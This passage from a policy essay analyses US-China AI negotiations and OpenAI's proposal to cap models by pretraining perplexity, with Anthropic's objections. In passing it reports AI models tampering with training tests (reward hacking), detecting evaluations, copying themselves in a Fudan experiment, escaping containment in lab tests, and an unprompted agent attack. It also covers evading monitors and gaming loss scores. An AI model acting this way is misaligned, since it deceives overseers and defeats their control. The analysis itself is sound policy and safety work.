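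China's definitions could narrow the agreement further. Breaking Defense reports that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off, a definition that excludes nearly everything an army would want to build. Both countries also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

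Nothing the two governments have announced so far would slow AI development. Even a clear agreement on military decisions would limit how armies use AI but leave companies free to train stronger models. In Shenzhen, Trump publicly opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That makes it harder for Americans to treat China's attitude as the only obstacle.

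The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation, and reports of accidents would give both governments evidence about the danger. But China may cut off such contacts over unrelated disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen.

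Broader efforts have produced more text but lack the countries that matter most. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. He cannot compel the United States or China to take part.

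### Threatening to hold China back

Several writers have proposed ways to win more concessions from China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) assume that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently second. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", meaning restrictions that would hold Chinese AI back, and to use the threat to get a mutual deal. The obvious things to restrict are chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power.

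An example with invented numbers shows how the threat could work. Suppose Beijing values winning the race at 10, losing it at 0 and second place under a deal at 3. It estimates a 50 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent risk that a race causes a disaster, which would lower its payoff by 10. Racing is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 3.5, which is more than 3, so Beijing rejects the deal.

| What changes | Value of racing | Value of the deal | Better choice for Beijing |
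| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3 | Race |
| Throttling would cut China's chance of winning to 30 percent | 1.5 | 3 | Deal |
| America throttles China even if it signs, so second place is worth only 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Race |
| Beijing puts the cost of a disaster at 20 | 2 | 3 | Deal |
| The deal lets China draw level | 3.5 | 5 | Deal |

The third row shows the main difficulty with the proposal. A threat gives China a reason to sign only if signing would spare it the punishment. Yet the United States already restricts China's access to chips, and it tightened the rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said after the meeting that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If Washington intends to keep the restrictions whatever China does, it has little to offer in return for China's agreement. To use them as leverage, it would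 have to offer to lift some, which many supporters of the controls would oppose.

China also has ways to reduce the pressure. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build up its own chip industry. Threatening to withhold chips that they aren't buying has little effect. Washington would have more leverage if it restricted access to chipmaking machines and rented computing power. But China can respond by restricting rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It did so in October 2025, and within weeks both governments suspended their latest measures.

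That truce gives Salib's idea some support, because it shows that the two countries can exchange one restriction for another. So does the 2015 hacking pledge, which China accepted after American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions. But while each government could easily see whether the other had lifted a trade restriction, it would be much harder to see whether a rival had slowed its research. Washington might therefore give up its leverage for a promise it couldn't check.

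### Agreeing on when to brake

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development must slow or pause when those signs appear. This avoids negotiating over how fast AI should advance. Her examples include a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in chip use. She accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly, and aims to make cheating detectable and not worth the consequences.

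A treaty that takes effect only if warning signs appear has an advantage over one that takes effect at once, because the parties don't have to agree about how dangerous AI is. An official who thinks the danger is remote can sign it, expecting that the warning signs will never appear and the treaty will never take effect. The two governments also don't have to settle their differences over censorship or military policy to agree that neither wants AI to escape human control.

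Once a warning sign appears, the parties could disagree about what it means. According to figures that Fudan University researchers quote, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its internal software in May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. Anthropic could call this evidence that AI is taking over AI research, while a rival could say it only shows that office software has improved. A government would feel the same pressure to explain the sign away that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, and it would also have a foreign rival to worry about. An agreement would therefore have to define warning signs numerically and have someone other than the developer measure them.

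The pact would also have to specify who slows down. American companies are ahead, so the warning signs would probably appear there first. If only the country with the warning sign has to stop, China can catch up, and on Gan's assumptions a six-month American lead would last only a year. If both must stop, China remains six months behind. The two sides would therefore argue over second place again when they wrote the rules.

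One possible model is the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, where Wagman chaired a risk group. The task force's members, including China and the United States, assess one another, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks then treat those countries as risky, which gives countries a reason to comply even when they don't trust one another. But this works best against countries that need the world's banks. In 2016 assessors found that America's rules for identifying the real owners of companies failed the standard, but the task force did not list the United States. No comparable group of countries could easily punish either the United States or China over AI.

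A deeper objection is that AI has commercial as well as military uses. Arms control can save a government money because missiles earn nothing, but AI brings in revenue and may raise productivity across the economy. Private companies also do most of the development. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Limits could also affect the two countries' industries differently. Chinese companies compete partly by letting anyone download their models, so a rule against releasing the weights of powerful models would hurt them more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

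Wagman's narrow focus on catastrophe addresses only part of this. Governments could leave medical or industrial uses of AI alone, but a pact would still have to forbid something profitable, because AI that does AI research is both one of her main warning signs and something companies want to speed up their work. However, AI's commercial value also gives negotiators more to offer. They could combine a cap on new frontier models with wider access to existing ones, or with lower trade barriers, so that China gained economically from an agreement that restricted its developers.

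### Whether Beijing might change its mind

Singer thinks Beijing might reconsider if Chinese companies found evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the table above, this corresponds to Beijing doubling its estimate of the harm a disaster would cause. This would require no threats. Chinese commentators were suspicious of American warnings, but evidence from Chinese laboratories would be harder to dismiss as marketing or an attempt to contain China.

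One early example offers little encouragement. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that a model from Alibaba had made a working copy of itself in 90 percent of trials, apparently crossing one of the red lines proposed in Beijing that March. The finding had no visible effect on China's willingness to limit development. It was fairly weak evidence of danger, though, because the researchers had given the model suitable tools and told it to copy itself. If a Chinese company's agents carried out an unprompted attack like the one on Hugging Face, that would be a better test of Singer's prediction.

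The strongest objection is that Chinese models are several months behind, so Chinese companies may see the worst warning signs only after American companies have moved on to something more dangerous. Evidence that AI is powerful can also make a government want it more. Officials who learned that a model could take over much of the internet might decide to stop building such models or to give the project to the army.

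The two governments could reduce the delay by studying the same evidence. Researchers from both countries could run identical tests on a Chinese model that anyone can download, and each government could have its own experts check the results. The tests would reveal no company secrets, and neither side would have to slow down first. The AI dialogue would be a natural place to arrange them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

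## The proposal to limit capability directly

In September 2026, Leicht and Singer listed the lack of an agreed industry standard for a limit as one of the obstacles to pacing. Two months later, OpenAI suggested a standard. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking how well models predict text. On 30 November Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become.

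### What Altman and Brockman proposed

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. They want limits even if researchers learn to make AI whose goals match its makers' intentions. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they think people might still be unable to control a system far beyond human understanding.

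The essay proposes coordinated restraint on the grounds that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. But it leaves out most of what an agreement would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The essay says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

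Pachocki proposed that companies stay below the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### How perplexity works

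Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity, which he explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To test it, researchers take text that it didn't see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the true ones probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

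perplexity = (1/*p*<sub>1</sub> × 1/*p*<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/*p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

Suppose a text has three words, each a single token, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is the cube root of the product of the inverses, 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, which is 4. A model guessing at random among four equally likely words would get the same score, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores are better, a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

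Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss. It is 1.39 in the example. OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Those figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or a perplexity of about 2, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

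OpenAI could reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the scores of OpenAI's models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the sudden change. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

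### Why text prediction might stand in for capability

Predicting the next word can require a lot of knowledge. To predict what follows "17 × 23 =", a model has to multiply. To predict the next line of a program, it helps to work out what the program is for.

Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, because good prediction lets a computer store text in less space. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to store, since 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, so the three words in the example take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. To compress text further, a model has to learn more of the text's regularities, many of which come from facts, logic and human behaviour.

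Perplexity also stays useful longer than most tests. A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, whereas loss has kept tracking progress, as Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Using perplexity doesn't require guessing in advance which abilities will matter.

But a loss score doesn't show which abilities a model has. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is detached from practical tests, and that nobody knows how low loss can go, since some text is unpredictable however good the model is. The measure is also poorly suited to Altman and Brockman's aim of limiting AI relative to people. Language models became better than people at predicting the next token years ago, so the score can't show how far a model exceeds human ability at anything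 else.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article valuable and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the scores. He then gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training on tasks. Kaplan supported this with scores from an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models.

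| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's longer record also supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress. Such a limit would matter more now that pretraining is improving quickly again.

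Pachocki had anticipated this objection and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reviewed the idea for the AI Futures Project in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They see the gap as a reason to add other limits rather than reject this one. They think the gap could be large, because reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

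Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could make its model's score look worse almost without reducing the model's abilities. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give a true token containing Z a probability of zero. A subtler change would be enough. If a company trained a model with a loss of 0.70 to give one true token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, each of those tokens would add 13.8 to the total instead of about 0.7, and the average would rise to 0.83.

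Outside auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether its score improved. Larsen and colleagues expect the auditors to catch blatant cases but think it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have an honest reason to change its training method in a way that also makes its loss look worse.

Even two honest companies can get different scores because they divide text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4 as one token, the perplexity is 4. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, although it has predicted the word equally well. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit unless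 it were adjusted. OpenAI employees replied that this was not hard to correct. One way would be to calculate the average per character instead of per token.

The third drawback is that companies under a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path". If a training exercise rewards a model for passing a test, the model may learn to tamper with the test. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of such exercises and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

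The cost of reinforcement learning might limit this shift. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may get only one score for a long attempt at a task. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calls the method extremely inefficient for this kind of model, but also credits it with dramatic improvements in o1, o3 and GPT-5. Companies have already paid for reinforcement learning when it was the best way forward, so they would probably do so again under a cap. Kaplan's third point is therefore a strong objection to capping pretraining alone, but a much weaker one if the agreement also limits reinforcement learning.

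Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with a proposal from Amodei, under which a company would wait some time after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic adds measures of how well people oversee its AI agents and of how it divides its compute.

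Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic called a limit on capability infeasible. Pachocki offered his data as a first step, and OpenAI employees said they weren't making a specific proposal yet. Kaplan wrote that he was eager to collaborate and that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks. On 30 November, Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its scores, and Kaplan published them four days later.

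### Perplexity, benchmarks and compute compared

| | Training compute | Perplexity | Benchmark scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it measures | Arithmetic done in training | Prediction of unseen text after pretraining | Performance on chosen tasks |
| Before training | Developers can calculate it from the plan | Developers can forecast it from smaller runs | Developers can only guess roughly |
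| During training | Meters can count it | Evaluators can test each saved version | Evaluators can test saved versions, but later training may raise scores sharply |
| After training | Inspectors need trustworthy records | Evaluators need the raw pretrained model | Evaluators can test the finished model |
| Ways to evade it | Hidden chips, split runs, better methods, distillation | Deliberately bad predictions, more reinforcement learning | Training a model to fail tests, or keeping its best tools from the testers |

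A limit on benchmark scores may catch a dangerous model only after it exists, which may be too late. Loss gives earlier warning because a company can predict it fairly well from the size of the model and the amount of training data, as *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) recounts. An unfamiliar method could make the prediction wrong, but the company could still stop training partway through.

Perplexity also reflects improvements in method, so governments would not have to keep lowering the limit as they would with a compute threshold. According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which applies above that figure, would not cover them. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI development.

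Compute is much easier to check from outside than perplexity, because nobody can measure the perplexity of a model they don't know about. A perplexity limit between the United States and China would require each country's inspectors to test the other's unreleased models. It would also require counting chips to rule out secret training.

A cap on perplexity also leaves researchers free to find better methods. Those methods could leak to rivals, or the company could use them all at once when the cap ended, much like the compute overhang in the 2023 debate. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, prefers limits on compute for this reason. Larsen and colleagues also rank perplexity below other ways of pacing, and would restrict research on pretraining methods too. They still favour the cap as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the benefit of the time it gains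 could outweigh the harm from the later jump in capability.

### Whether to trust limits that companies set

On 24 November, two days after Pachocki's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen sources. Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

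Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back models, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of employees agree with them. But if the sources are right, the companies may already lack the safeguards that Altman and Brockman want them to demonstrate. A perplexity limit would at least apply to internal models.

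In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, dismisses the OpenAI essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems a fair description of OpenAI's current constraints, because a limit with no number or date doesn't restrict anything. Stein-Perlman says nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming development is safe, a problem that adding a number wouldn't solve. If the companies decide when their own safeguards are adequate, they will have the same incentive to say yes that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

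The Rupture Brief objects that each company would calculate its own score on private code. It also notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, although Kaplan's post supports embedded evaluators and independent testers. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but outsiders have no figures for this. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing.

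A third party could fix the problem of private scoring fairly easily. Larsen and colleagues think it could build one set of test text for all frontier companies. It would have to keep the text secret, replace it regularly and check that each company submitted the model it was really using. Enforcing the limit would require a government or a contract with penalties. An agreement among the companies alone would face the antitrust risk described earlier.
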